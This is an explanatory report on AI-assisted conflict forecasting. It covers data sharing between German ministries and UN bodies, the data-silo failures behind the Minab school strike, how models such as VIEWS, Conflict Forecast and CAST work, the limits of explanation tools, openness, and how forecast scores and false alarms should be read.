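According to a ministry official's slides released under freedom of information (Mangelsdorf 2020, *KI in der Krisenfrüherkennung*), the models combined event data with structural data (slow-moving facts about a country, such as its poverty rate) and mainly predicted conflict deaths. The models were not causal, so a high forecast did not identify what was driving the risk. Staff then combined the forecasts with qualitative judgement in a single product, sometimes just a map. A working group of several ministries used the results, and the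 foreign ministry offered the platform itself to other ministries.

These documents show that ministries share forecasts and tools. They do not establish whether other ministries put their own data into PREVIEW, or whether embassy cables or intelligence reports were added to the 41 public sources after the first phase.

Even less is clear about the prediction hub in Munich. According to the 2018 answer, the defence ministry was developing analysis platforms jointly with other ministries. The Center for Crisis Early Warning's *Information to the Symposium on Crisis Early Warning* lists the foreign ministry as co-organiser and host of the Berlin meeting in September 2025. This shows that the institutions are in contact, but not that they exchange data.

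The German government has been giving parliament less information about its use of AI. In July 2024 it refused to give most details about AI in the police and intelligence services, even in classified form (Bundesregierung, 2024). In November 2025 it extended the refusal to everything under the defence ministry, apart from the particulars it chose to include (Bundesregierung, 2025). Members of parliament had asked what data each AI system used and whether agencies had respected legal limits on the purposes for which they collected the data. An answer to the second question could have shown whether a firewall existed. For the rest of the administration, the government referred members to a public register of AI systems and to annexes.

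The government argued that an adversary who knew which data the intelligence services buy could falsify them before the purchase. It also argued that opponents could infer how ready the armed forces are to fight. The first argument is reasonable for a little-known commercial feed but much weaker for World Bank statistics or UCDP's death counts, which forecasters openly use. The government also refused to deposit the answers in parliament's secure reading room, saying that even a small circle of readers was too risky.

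Anyone who asked about the Munich hub would probably get the same refusal. That would not show whether the hub mixes civilian and military data or has a firewall that prevents it.

### UN bodies and their suppliers

UN peacekeepers log incidents in a database called SAGE. Researchers have suggested training a model on it to produce maps that colour each district by its risk of clashes or attacks on civilians. *Predictive Technologies in Conflict Prevention* (Albrecht, 2023) found that this had not happened, partly because the quality of the records varied between places and over time.

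The other obstacle is the danger to informants. UN analysts often depend on local people for information they cannot get elsewhere, and armed groups may attack anyone they suspect of informing. Albrecht notes that the danger would grow if fighters knew that such reports influenced where the UN sends peacekeepers. Keeping SAGE out of forecasting therefore protects informants, but Albrecht gives this as one of several reasons for the separation. It seems to be partly a safeguard and partly the result of unfinished work.

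Other UN tools use public speech. Qatalog processes radio talk shows and Twitter posts in 39 languages, and Sparrow is meant to separate posts by real people from those by bots. As of 2023, both tracked current trends and did not make forecasts. UNDP's Crisis Risk Dashboard combines many kinds of data for monitoring, and its team was adding software to detect warning signals in hostile online discussion.

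Some UN offices and missions also use Dataminr and Predata, commercial products that analyse social media and, their suppliers claim, give early warning of conflict. Albrecht cites doubts that such products are precise enough for peacekeepers to act on. An outsider who knows only the products' names cannot tell whether the suppliers keep the UN's searches apart from those of a government client, or how long they store them. The same uncertainty applies to Aldebaran, the Dubai intelligence firm, and its defence-ministry clients. The contracts might answer these questions.

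### The Minab school strike

The clearest example of the harm a neglected data silo can do comes from military targeting systems, which armed forces use to choose and approve what to strike, rather than from conflict early warning systems. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, US missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Most of what follows comes from anonymous officials, because the Pentagon had not released its investigation by mid-October.

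#### A remark in the wrong tool

The school stood beside a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. According to the American news site SAN, satellite images from 2013 show both inside one compound, while images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school.

In 2019, an American intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and wrote a remark about them in a digital tool. The tool had no link to the official database for developing targets, according to Bloomberg's reporting in the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*. The remark never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times in later years, but nobody corrected the database, which still listed it as a naval facility.

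That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often relies on people typing in updates. In 2020 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, said MIDB had "long-standing deficiencies". The Pentagon is replacing it with a more automated database called MARS, but the change is years behind schedule, and both are in use. At least two tools in which analysts record remarks on images have historically not been connected to the official database. A Pentagon targeting doctrine revised in April 2026, after the strike, says that no single system connects everyone involved and that staff should not rely on local databases.

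The gap is a silo rather than a firewall. Pentagon doctrine treats it as a defect, and none of these accounts describes it as protecting a source or a method.

#### Warnings and software

The missing link was only one of the failures. CNN reported in July that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts marking some Iranian records as out of date and in need of checking. Aydogan (2026), summarizing that report, writes that senior commanders set the alerts aside to move quickly. Much of the intelligence behind the opening strikes was more than ten years old. Analysts had updated mobile and higher-threat sites first, leaving fixed sites such as the school until last. Two of CNN's sources said commanders acted for "expediency" and that this directly contributed to the strike on the school.

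American doctrine also provides for target vetting, an optional check in which officials review new images and disagreements about what a site is. The Los Angeles Times reports that US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the campaign, vetted targets beforehand. One former senior official said skipping vetting before the first day of a war would be "unthinkable".

Bloomberg later reported on Maven, software from Palantir. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield. It also suggested which unit should strike a target and how.

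The Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that officials involved in the investigation told Bloomberg some Centcom staff had relied too heavily on Maven, expecting it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* adds that Maven had helped cut much of the work on target lists from hours to minutes. Nobody from the teams responsible for limiting civilian harm reviewed the site. CNN reported that Centcom's team had shrunk from ten people to one.

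Palantir replied that it was "not responsible for the underlying data" or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing pointed to a failure of its software. The company has since added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the functions said they had already found some anomalies. The additions show that Palantir can build the kind of check that some staff apparently thought they already had, though they do not prove that the old software malfunctioned.

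Heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* pointed to outdated data and found that a chatbot apparently played no decisive role. Early reports had suggested that a chatbot such as Claude chose the target.

The CNN and Bloomberg accounts can both be true, although one describes warnings that commanders ignored and the other describes staff waiting for warnings from software. Software can mark a record as old by reading its date, but to report that the building had become a school, it would have needed the analyst's remark, newer images or some other outside source. How much each failure contributed is uncertain without the investigation's report.

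#### Differing tolls and an unreleased report

The number of dead is disputed. Iranian state media reported at least 168 children and 14 teachers. Amnesty International counted 156 people, including 120 children. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) gives the same two figures as Amnesty, citing Drop Site News, which also counted 26 teachers. In March The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) put the total at 175 or more, and later reports based on Bloomberg's work give at least 123 children. The Los Angeles Times puts the total at nearly 200.

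The US government first denied striking the area, and President Trump said without evidence that Iran was responsible. NPR later confirmed that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry had found the United States responsible. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit. A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

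Investigators submitted their report in April, and Centcom then reviewed it. In mid-October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that the investigation had been almost complete for months. Senior officials intended to hold the report back until after the November elections at the earliest. The House armed services committee's defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the committee the final report within 30 days of completion, and the Senate's draft also sought to force its release.

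### The risks of connecting everything

Minab is a strong argument for linking databases. Some targeting experts hope that more links and more AI will reduce errors, for example through an automatic check against Google Maps that refers anomalies to a person. But a link between the two systems might not have saved the school, because several reviewers looked at the building after 2019 without correcting the record, and commanders reportedly overrode the alerts they had.

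Linking data can also spread a mistake. MIDB was already a shared database, and Pentagon doctrine describes it as the national source for both target lists and no-strike lists, which name places that forces must not attack. An official who checked the target list by looking up the building in the no-strike list would have consulted the same database twice.

Two checks catch fewer errors when they share a source, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose each check misses one outdated record in five. If they use separate evidence, both miss the same record 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. If they read the same database, they miss the same records, and 20% of outdated records get through. Conflict forecasting has a milder version of this problem. If two ministries both build their models on UCDP's death counts, both forecasts will leave out any attack that UCDP missed, and their agreement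 will look like confirmation.

Each connection between systems also increases the danger to sources. A peacekeeper who logs a villager's report in SAGE can roughly judge who will read it. If the UN feeds SAGE data into a shared forecasting platform, the readers may include governments that support one side in the war. Removing the villager's name may not protect them if only one person could have seen the event. The German government's worry about falsified data also applies, because an adversary who plants a false record in one database can get it into every system connected to that one.

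One compromise is to share a flag instead of the data. The analyst's tool could have sent the targeting database a notice that someone disputed the record, with a contact but no image or source. Similarly, the UN could give forecasters a risk level for a large district and keep the individual reports inside the mission. This reveals much less than a full connection, though even a flag shows that someone is watching a place.

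A flag also needs a rule requiring people to respond to it. The Pentagon could, for instance, bar any strike on a disputed target until a named officer has resolved the dispute. That would slow the opening of a campaign, and speed was reportedly why commanders overrode the alerts before Minab.

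## How the models produce forecasts and how much outsiders can inspect

Two teams can feed the same death counts into different models and get different forecasts for the same country. VIEWS, Conflict Forecast and CAST all rely mainly on decision trees, and each has enough public documentation for an outsider to follow most of the calculation.

A decision tree sorts past cases by a series of yes-or-no tests. One test might be whether more than ten people died in a country last month, and the next might be whether there was fighting across the border. The tree groups a new case with the past cases that had the same test results, and the forecast is the average of their outcomes. A small tree is easy to read, but most systems use hundreds. A random forest averages many trees, each built from a random part of the data. Gradient boosting adds trees one at a time, each built to correct the errors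 of the earlier ones. Both methods usually forecast better than a single tree, but they combine too many trees for a person to read the result line by line.

### VIEWS

The VIEWS team's *Forecasting fatalities* (2022) gives the fullest account of the system's design and covers the version that ran until March 2023. The team forecasts the number of deaths in fighting that involves at least one government. It does this for each country and each PRIO-GRID cell, for every month from one to 36 months ahead.

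The team built 48 country-level models by pairing different sets of inputs with different algorithms. Every set includes recent deaths, the time since the last serious violence and population size. One set adds measures of democracy, another adds development statistics, and another adds the news topics that Mueller and Rauh produce. The sets for map cells include drought during the local growing season and the distance to diamond deposits.

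The team trained these models on 1990–2012, produced forecasts for 2013–2016 and compared them with the deaths UCDP had recorded. The raw forecasts tended to be too low and too similar to one another, and some models even predicted negative deaths. To correct this, the team fitted a smooth curve for each model that changes the size of its forecasts without reversing their order. It then combined the corrected forecasts in a weighted sum:

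F = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_K f_K

Here F is the ensemble's forecast for one country in one month, K is the number of models, f₁ to f_K are their forecasts, and w₁ to w_K are the weights that set how much each model counts. The forecasts are on a logarithmic scale. If three models forecast 2, 3 and 4, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the weighted sum is 2.7, which corresponds to e^2.7 − 1, or about 14 deaths.

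A genetic algorithm finds the weights, which do not have to add up to one. It starts with 100 random sets, scores each one on the years 2013–2016, mixes the better sets together, randomly alters some of the results and repeats the process 500 times. Because the search is random, someone who reruns the code may get different weights unless the team has saved the original ones.

Some of the 48 models work in two stages, an approach known as a hurdle model. It suits conflict data because 87.5% of country-months and 99.6% of cell-months have no deaths at all. One part of the model estimates the chance of any deaths, another estimates how many there would be, and the forecast is the product:

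E(Y | x) = P(Y > 0 | x) × E(Y | Y > 0, x)

Y is the number of deaths and x stands for the inputs. E(Y | x) is the expected number of deaths given those inputs, P(Y > 0 | x) is the chance of at least one death, and E(Y | Y > 0, x) is the expected number if there are any. A 10% chance of violence that would kill 100 people gives a forecast of 0.1 × 100 = 10 deaths.

The team fits the "how many" part to the logarithm of deaths, so the result depends on whether the software converts back from logarithms before or after multiplying by 10%. If it multiplies first, the same inputs give e^(0.1 × ln 101) − 1, or about 0.6 deaths instead of 10. The technical report describes the product as a number of deaths but does not state the order of the two steps, so a reader has to look in the code.

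The cell-level models predicted roughly where violence would occur, but they almost always predicted far too few deaths. The team therefore adjusts the cell forecasts so that their total is close to the country's forecast. As a result, a district's forecast can rise because the national forecast has changed, even if nothing is new in the district.

VIEWS has replaced this version twice, most recently in November 2025, according to its *Model Directory*. It has also changed how it combines models. Zakotianskyi's *Explainable Probabilistic Forecasting of Conflict Related Fatalities* (2024) describes the early 2023 release as a plain average of 21 models, which is the same formula with equal weights. For each place and month, VIEWS forecasts the expected number of deaths and the probability of at least 25 deaths in a country or at least one in a cell, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions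 (FAQ)*.

### Conflict Forecast

Mueller and Rauh's model estimates the chance that armed conflict will break out within 12 months in a country currently at peace. Zakotianskyi tried to reproduce the model with open tools in a master's thesis, *Beyond Closed Doors* (2025), which contains the most detailed outside description of it.

A month counts as armed conflict if more than 0.5 people per million inhabitants die in fighting. That means more than five deaths in a country of 10 million. In India, with about 1.4 billion people, it means more than 700, so a month with 500 battle deaths there would count as peace. VIEWS uses a threshold of 25 deaths for every country. The two systems can therefore publish very different probabilities of "armed conflict" for a large country even when they forecast the same level of violence.

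The inputs are 15 monthly news topic shares, several measures of past deaths, the time since the last conflict, fighting in neighbouring countries and population. To train the model, the team labels each peaceful month by whether conflict broke out in the following 12 months. It leaves out months when a country was already at war, to focus the model on outbreaks. The team cannot yet label the most recent 12 months, so a model trained in January 2024 can learn only from months up to January 2023.

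The project produces a monthly risk for each country and for map cells. The team has published results for three versions of the model, using only news topics, only conflict history, or both, so outsiders can see how much the news adds.

How often the team retrains the model is less clear. Zakotianskyi's thesis says in one passage that the team trains a single model once and reuses it across years, but in another that the team's procedure inspired the thesis's own month-by-month retraining. Perhaps the team retrains the model and keeps only its settings fixed. The current code would settle the question, but the team has not released it.

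### CAST

CAST predicts the number of violent events, whether or not anyone dies. ACLED's *CAST methodology* describes separate forecasts for battles, explosions and other remote violence, and attacks on civilians, plus the total. Each forecast covers a province, a country or the whole world over four weeks. ACLED publishes forecasts every week for the next six four-week periods.

Most of CAST's inputs come from ACLED's own data, including recent violence, fighting in neighbouring provinces and the number of active armed groups. CAST also uses population, infant mortality, political institutions and the time of year. The training data start in January 2018. The algorithm is a form of gradient boosting with a Tweedie objective, a setting designed for counts that are mostly zero.

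ACLED forecasts each level separately, so the forecasts for a country's provinces may not add up to the forecast for the whole country. Suppose, with invented figures, that CAST predicts 10 battles in one province, 6 in the only other province and 20 in the country as a whole. The provincial forecasts total 16, which is 4 fewer than the national forecast. ACLED closes such gaps with an adjustment that changes the forecasts as little as possible. If all three forecasts counted equally, the provincial ones would each rise by 4/3 and the national one would fall by 4/3, giving about 11.3, 7.3 and 18.7. In practice the adjustment is weighted, and it also covers the global level and the different types of event. A province's published forecast therefore depends partly on forecasts for unrelated places and types of violence.

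ACLED also publishes a low and a high estimate for each forecast. To set these bounds, it runs the model on past periods, records the forecast errors for each province or country, and makes the bounds wide enough to cover a chosen share of those errors, such as 95%. It then smooths the bounds and applies a few special rules, for instance when the forecast would fall outside them.

### Neural networks and language models

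Researchers working with decision trees have to decide in advance how to describe the past, for example as "deaths in neighbouring cells over the last six months", but a neural network can learn its own descriptions from the raw record. HydraNet, the model in von der Maase's *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025), takes the history of violence as a sequence of monthly maps. Each pixel is a PRIO-GRID cell, and its brightness represents the number of deaths. The network processes the maps in order and produces forecasts for the next 36 months, giving the chance and scale of three kinds of violence in each cell.

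HydraNet uses only past conflict data, and von der Maase reports better results than the 2021 version of VIEWS. It runs the network many times, randomly switching off parts of it each time, to produce a range of possible futures for each cell. Outsiders can easily check the inputs, which are UCDP's public death counts. But the patterns the network has found are spread over a very large number of internal weights, none of which has a nameable meaning on its own.

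DynAttn is easier to inspect. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (Iacus, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tests it on VIEWS data. Before the data enter the network, the software multiplies each input by a number called a gate. Training pushes most gates towards zero, which switches those inputs off. A reader can look at the gates to see which inputs the network receives, but not how it uses them. Iacus and colleagues also removed inputs one at a time to see how the forecasts changed, and found that recent and nearby violence mattered most over short horizons and that country characteristics that change slowly added little.

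Language-model forecasters start from a question in ordinary words. Typically, software searches for recent news, gives the articles to the model and asks for a probability, often several times, and averages the answers. The Economist reports that ForecastBench, a non-profit, uses ACLED's data to test general-purpose forecasting models. Language models can also explain their answers, but the explanation is a separate output and may not match how the model produced the probability. A reviewer could test a stated reason by removing the article it cites and running the question again.

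It is unclear whether RAND's Integrated Strategic Forecasting works this way. The Economist calls it an AI forecasting system but does not describe its model, inputs or training.

The Economist wanted to know whether a popular uprising was likely in Iran, but the system's 20% figure was for regime collapse or replacement. These are different events, because an uprising can fail and a regime can fall to a coup or a foreign army without one. The article does not specify whether an orderly succession would count as replacement. According to the magazine, many experts would have given a lower figure, but without the system's inputs or reasoning they cannot tell whether its figure was higher because it used evidence they had missed or because it covered more kinds of event.

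### What an explanation tool gives

Operators increasingly publish explanations alongside their forecasts. CAST's dashboard has a feature called "What's driving the forecasts?", and Conflict Forecast shows which news topics raise or lower a country's risk, as Schincariol (2026), in *The geometry of conflict*, points out. A common way to produce such explanations is additive attribution, which splits one forecast into contributions from each input:

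f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_J

Here f(x) is the forecast for a place with inputs x, φ₀ is a baseline forecast, J is the number of inputs, and φ₁ to φ_J are the amounts that the inputs add to or subtract from that baseline. The baseline is usually the average forecast, but an analyst can choose another, such as the forecast for a calm place.

The method always gives an answer that adds up, but the answer can be arbitrary when inputs move together. Suppose a model has two inputs, deaths and conflict news, each either high or low. In all the past data, both were high or both were low. Conflict followed in 10% of the calm cases and 50% of the violent ones. Many models fit this record perfectly, including these three:

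| Model | Credit to deaths | Credit to news | Forecast if both are high | Forecast if only deaths are high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses deaths only | 40 points | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Uses news only | 0 | 40 points | 50% | 10% |
| Uses both equally | 20 points | 20 points | 50% | 30% |

All three models raise the forecast from the calm baseline of 10% to 50% for a violent place, but the explanation for the increase is different for each model. The data provide no reason to prefer one over the others. The model a team ends up with may depend on the order of the columns or a random number in the software. An official who reads that "news coverage" drives the risk therefore learns very little about the country, because that explanation describes only one of the models.

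The differences start to matter when deaths and conflict news stop rising and falling together. If a government expels foreign reporters while the killing goes on, deaths may stay high while conflict news falls, and the three forecasts range from 10% to 50%. An attribution would be useful then, because it would show the official that the model depends on the news.

To help interpret its ensemble's forecasts, VIEWS publishes surrogate models, which are simple curves fitted to those forecasts. In the 2022 tests, recent deaths alone accounted for about 91% of the variation in forecasts six months ahead. A separate surrogate that used only democracy and infant mortality accounted for about 17%. The figures add up to more than 100% because the predictors overlap. Poor, partly democratic countries also tend to have had more deaths recently. VIEWS warns that its surrogates give only partial insight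 and do not indicate causes.

An attribution also covers only the inputs the model was given. Scognamillo, the UNDP official, told The Economist that the available data often miss what sets off a crisis. Growing inequality, for instance, may matter less than a change in how people perceive it. If the inputs don't include perception, the tool will divide its influence among the inputs correlated with it.

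### Readable models and audit trails

People don't need a separate explanation of a model when they can read the model itself. The Early Warning Project at the US Holocaust Memorial Museum ranks countries each year by their risk of a new mass killing. Zakotianskyi describes its model as a logistic regression with around 20 predictors. A reader with a list of the predictors and their weights could calculate a country's risk on a spreadsheet. Overlapping predictors are still a problem because the weights can shift between them, but the reader can see the actual calculation.

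Schincariol's model, ShapeFinder, takes the last year of violence in an area and searches the historical record for sequences with a similar shape, even if they were faster, slower or more spread out. It bases its forecast on what happened next in those cases. For fighting on the Kenya–Somalia border in 2022, the closest matches included episodes in Egypt, Algeria and the Mali–Niger border area. A regional expert can inspect the matches and object that, say, the Egyptian case involved a very different army. Such concrete objections are hard to make to a gradient-boosting model.

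Neither kind of model lets readers trace its inputs back to the underlying reports. Readers need an audit trail to do that. *"Beating the news" with EMBERS* (Ramakrishnan et al., 2014) describes a system that had one. EMBERS was an American system that forecast protests and other civil unrest in ten Latin American countries. It ran continuously from November 2012, using tweets, news, blogs, economic indicators and other sources. Analysts could open a warning and see why the system had issued it and which data it had used.

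An audit trail can reveal that a warning rests on a hoax or on one story copied many times, whereas an attribution would show only that "social media" had raised the score. But an analyst can confirm that every document behind a warning is genuine and still not know whether the model weighted them sensibly. The same limit applies to VIEWS, where a reader could trace a cell's recent deaths back through UCDP's records but could not trace how the ensemble used them to produce a forecast.

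These options are hard to compare partly because different sectors define "interpretability" and "explainability" differently. PRIO held a panel with staff from ACLED, Conflict Forecast and the Early Warning Project to clarify the two terms. A ministry that asks a supplier for an "explainable" model could receive a short formula, a bar chart of each input's contribution to the forecast, or a paragraph of generated text.

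### What outsiders can obtain

Rød, Gåsste and Hegre's *A review and comparison of conflict early warning systems* (2024) concluded that access to data and code needed to improve. It also found that the systems differed considerably in their key settings but overlapped a good deal in the countries they ranked as most at risk. All three researchers had contributed to the 2022 report from VIEWS, the field's most open project, so they were partly reviewing their own field's standards.

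Six systems compare roughly as follows. "Undisclosed" means that neither the operator's documentation nor outside accounts mention a public copy, whether the operator refused to release one or said nothing.

| System | Input data | Code | Trained model | Past forecasts | Known users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIEWS | Partial | Public | Undisclosed | Public | Partial: UNDP, the EU's diplomatic service, the UN's commission for Western Asia |
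| Conflict Forecast | Partial | Partial | Undisclosed | Public | Partial: Britain's foreign ministry, for a related model |
| CAST | Partial | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Partial | Partial: UN agencies, Dutch foreign ministry |
| PREVIEW | Partial | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Partial: German ministries |
| ICEWS | Partial | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Partial: US military and intelligence |
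| RAND's system | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Partial: one figure for Iran | Undisclosed |

Some of these entries are debatable. VIEWS says its online repository contains all the code it uses for prediction, but in an August 2025 thesis, Zakotianskyi found that some models were not open-source and that the full dataset was not available. The team may have released more since then. The source data are public, as PRIO (2026) confirms for a current VIEWS project, but an outsider would also need the assembled table that the model receives.

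Conflict Forecast has become less open. According to Zakotianskyi, the team used to share its input data and code but has released no new reproducible code since 2022. In 2024 it published only the records from 2010 onwards, about 40% of the training data.

A trained model's trees and weights are fixed. An outsider who had the model could change one input and see how the forecast moved, without relying on the operator's explanation. Access to the code and data is almost as useful, but retraining involves random steps and may produce a slightly different model.

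Publishing the details also exposes mistakes. The 2022 VIEWS report discloses that UCDP could date many deaths in the war between Ethiopia and Eritrea only to the period from January to June 2000, and that the team's software had assigned them all to June, giving that month more than 48,000 deaths. The team said it would correct this in the next version. Closed systems presumably contain similar errors that outsiders could not notice.

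### Does openness cost accuracy?

Zakotianskyi's thesis found that an open model could "match, and even slightly surpass" a partly closed one. This is the most direct test of an argument operators could use to defend secrecy, that the best forecasts depend on data or methods they cannot share.

The thesis compared models on outbreaks from 2018 to 2023, using a score between 0 and 1 that is higher when a model catches more outbreaks with fewer false alarms. Conflict Forecast's best model scored 0.7289. Zakotianskyi reached 0.6946 using only the data that the Conflict Forecast team has released, then rebuilt the longer historical record from UCDP's free data. A model trained on that record alone scored 0.7279, and one that also used Conflict Forecast's news topics scored 0.7316.

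The winning margin of 0.0027 is too small to mean much, since the standard deviation of the scores in one of the thesis's tuning tests was about 0.07. Zakotianskyi also chose how much data to set aside for tuning partly by looking at scores on the test years, which favours the open model. The model with the highest score used news topics that another team had extracted from a commercial archive, so it was not fully open. The score of 0.7279 is better evidence, because anyone can obtain the data behind it.

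For countries that had been at peace for at least five years, the best open model scored 0.2184, somewhat worse than Conflict Forecast's 0.2358. Warnings of outbreaks in these countries would be the most valuable, and the news archive may help more there. However, this difference is also small, and both scores are low.

In 2022 the VIEWS team also tried adding monthly risk ratings from a commercial supplier, Political Risk Services. The ratings made a "discernible but very marginal contribution", and the team planned to drop them so that the system could stay public. Together with the earlier evidence, this suggests that models built mainly on past violence lose little accuracy by using only public data. These results do not show whether classified intelligence would improve a forecast, and nobody has published such a comparison.

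An open model can still be very hard to interpret. Zakotianskyi's best model feeds the output of one set of models into another and then averages the result with a third. Zakotianskyi acknowledges in the thesis that this makes the model harder to explain.

### Rules instead of black boxes

Tshilidzi Marwala, the rector of the United Nations University (UNU), thinks readability should come first. In UNU's *From Black Box to Watchtower* (2026), he argues that officials who act on a score they cannot question are "outsourcing" their judgement, and he recommends two rule-based methods as underappreciated alternatives.

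Rough set theory groups cases that look the same on the recorded conditions. If all past cases in a group had the same outcome, whether conflict or peace, the method treats the rule for that group as certain. If the outcomes were mixed, the group falls into a boundary region, which shows analysts where the evidence is unclear. Fuzzy logic replaces yes-or-no conditions with degrees, so a country might count as 0.7 "high tension". Both methods produce rules in words that a diplomat can check and dispute.

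Marwala gives no accuracy figures, and the method may struggle because wars are rare and countries with similar data often have different outcomes. Basic rough set theory puts a group of similar cases in the boundary region whether one in two led to war or one in 500. A ministry needs to know which. Versions of the method that tolerate exceptions can separate the two, but someone has to choose how many exceptions to allow, and the rules start to resemble ordinary probabilities.

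There is little evidence in this field that readable models must forecast worse. Schincariol reports that ShapeFinder, a readable model, was more accurate than the VIEWS ensemble. On the Kenya–Somalia border in the first half of 2023, VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in 19 cells and ShapeFinder in 8, while 7 cells actually had that many. That is one chosen example, and the VIEWS team has since replaced the version used in the comparison.

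A forecasting contest provides stronger evidence. It drew 13 teams and 23 models, which had to forecast deaths from July 2024 to June 2025 as ranges of possible outcomes (PRIO, 2024). PRIO reported that, as of February 2025, the leader for both countries and map cells was Conflictology, a benchmark the VIEWS team had supplied for comparison. Conflictology treats the death counts of recent months as the likely outcomes for future months, a calculation anyone could do by hand. Its weakness, also easy to see, is that it predicts no deaths in a country that has had none recently.

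New conflicts are therefore the most important test of complex models, because the simple benchmark is useless there. Marwala ends the article by calling for hybrids that keep a complex model to find the risk and use a readable one to explain it. These hybrids have the same problem as surrogates, because the explanation may contain reasons that had no part in the forecast. An operator could reduce the problem by publishing how often the two models agree and withholding the explanation when they don't.

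## What a forecast score means and when it justifies an alarm

An official who can follow every step of a model still needs to know what its output measures before acting on it. Most conflict forecasts give a probability, an expected number of deaths or events, or a distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible outcome.

A probability means little without a stated event, place and period, as RAND's 20% for Iran showed. Naik (2026) reports in *Wall Street is gaining access to new catastrophe models to help predict* that RAND's model draws partly on the pooled opinions of non-experts. The outcome in Iran alone cannot show whether 20% was right, because an event with a 20% chance fails to happen four times in five. Researchers can test probabilities only by comparing many of them with what happened.

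An expected number is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. ACLED's CAST forecast for July 2024 was 12,348 violent events worldwide. Such a total can be close to the actual count even when the forecasts for individual provinces are poor, because errors in opposite directions cancel. The International Organisation for Migration's forecast of 304,362 displaced people in Somalia is less precise than it looks. One of its data scientists told The Economist in April that it might be only a few percent off, which is still about 10,000 people.

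An average can also hide the risk of a catastrophe. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) compares two forecasts that both average 1.2 deaths. One gives a 99% chance of no deaths and a 1% chance of 120, while the other gives a 40% chance of no deaths and a 60% chance of two. (The article has one death instead of two, but that would average only 0.6.) An aid agency would prepare very differently for these two forecasts.

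A distribution shows that difference. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Center for Crisis Early Warning in Munich builds one from a hurdle model. If the chance of any deaths in a map cell in a given month is 2%, the software draws 20 of its 1,000 simulated outcomes from a range of positive death counts and sets the other 980 to zero. A user concerned about massacres can then count how many of the 1,000 outcomes exceed 100 deaths.

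### How researchers score forecasts

For yes-or-no alarms, the basic measures are recall (the share of real onsets that the model flagged), precision (the share of alarms that proved right) and the false-alarm rate (the share of peaceful cases that the model flagged). If the false-alarm rate is 5%, the share of alarms that are false can still be far higher.

Many papers instead report the AUC, or area under the curve. It is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen onset a higher score than a randomly chosen peaceful case, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model whose probabilities are all ten times too high can still have an excellent AUC. A user who plans to act on the probabilities also needs to know whether the model is well calibrated. In a well-calibrated model, for example, the event happens in about 30% of the cases given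 a probability of 30%.

For distributions, the main measure in the VIEWS challenge was the continuous ranked probability score:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx

Here y is the actual number of deaths, F(x) is the forecast probability of x deaths or fewer, and 1[x ≥ y] is 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. A perfect forecast scores zero. Hegre and colleagues give an example with two forecasts. Forecast A gives a 90% chance of no deaths and a 10% chance of 101. Forecast B gives a 50% chance of no deaths and a 50% chance of 120.

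| Actual deaths | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.01 | 30 |
| 101 | 81.81 | 30 |
| Average | 41.41 | 30 |

When nobody dies, A's score is (0.9 − 1)² × 101 = 1.01. B has the better average because A scores so badly when there is violence. But this average gives the two outcomes equal weight, and most real country-months have no deaths. If 87% of months had none, as in the VIEWS data, and the rest had 101, A would score about 11.5 and B would still score 30. Which forecast scores better therefore depends on the mix of cases in the test.

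The scores also rise and fall with the wars. For map cells in Africa and the Middle East, the same forecast of zero deaths everywhere scored 0.13 in 2020 and 1.14 in 2022. So a ministry cannot compare one supplier's score for 2020 with another's for 2022.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a model covers 1,000 country-months of peace, and conflict breaks out after 10 of them. The model has 80% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate.

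| | Conflict breaks out | Peace continues | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 8 | 49.5 | 57.5 |
| No alarm | 2 | 940.5 | 942.5 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Of about 58 alarms, 8 are right, a precision of roughly 14%. The supplier could truthfully advertise that the model catches 80% of onsets and is right in 95% of all cases, but a model that never raised an alarm would be right in 99%. The alarms are still informative, because the risk in the months they flag is 14% instead of the usual 1%.

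Real models have the same problem. The VoxEU column *Why we fail to prevent civil wars*, by two forecasters, describes a model that caught almost 90% of civil war outbreaks a year ahead but also raised false alarms in 20% of cases without an outbreak. Outbreaks occur in roughly 2% of cases. In 1,000 cases, the model would catch about 18 of 20 outbreaks and raise 196 false alarms, so about 8% of its alarms would be right.

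Precision can look much better in a test than in use if researchers change the mix of cases. *Catching the trigger*, a study of conflict between states by the Dutch think-tank HCSS, used 9,736 cases, half of them peaceful. Balancing the cases like this is a normal way to help an algorithm learn from rare events. But in a test set with 500 onsets and 500 peaceful cases, the model in the table above would raise 400 correct alarms and 25 false ones, so its precision would be 94% even though the model had not improved.

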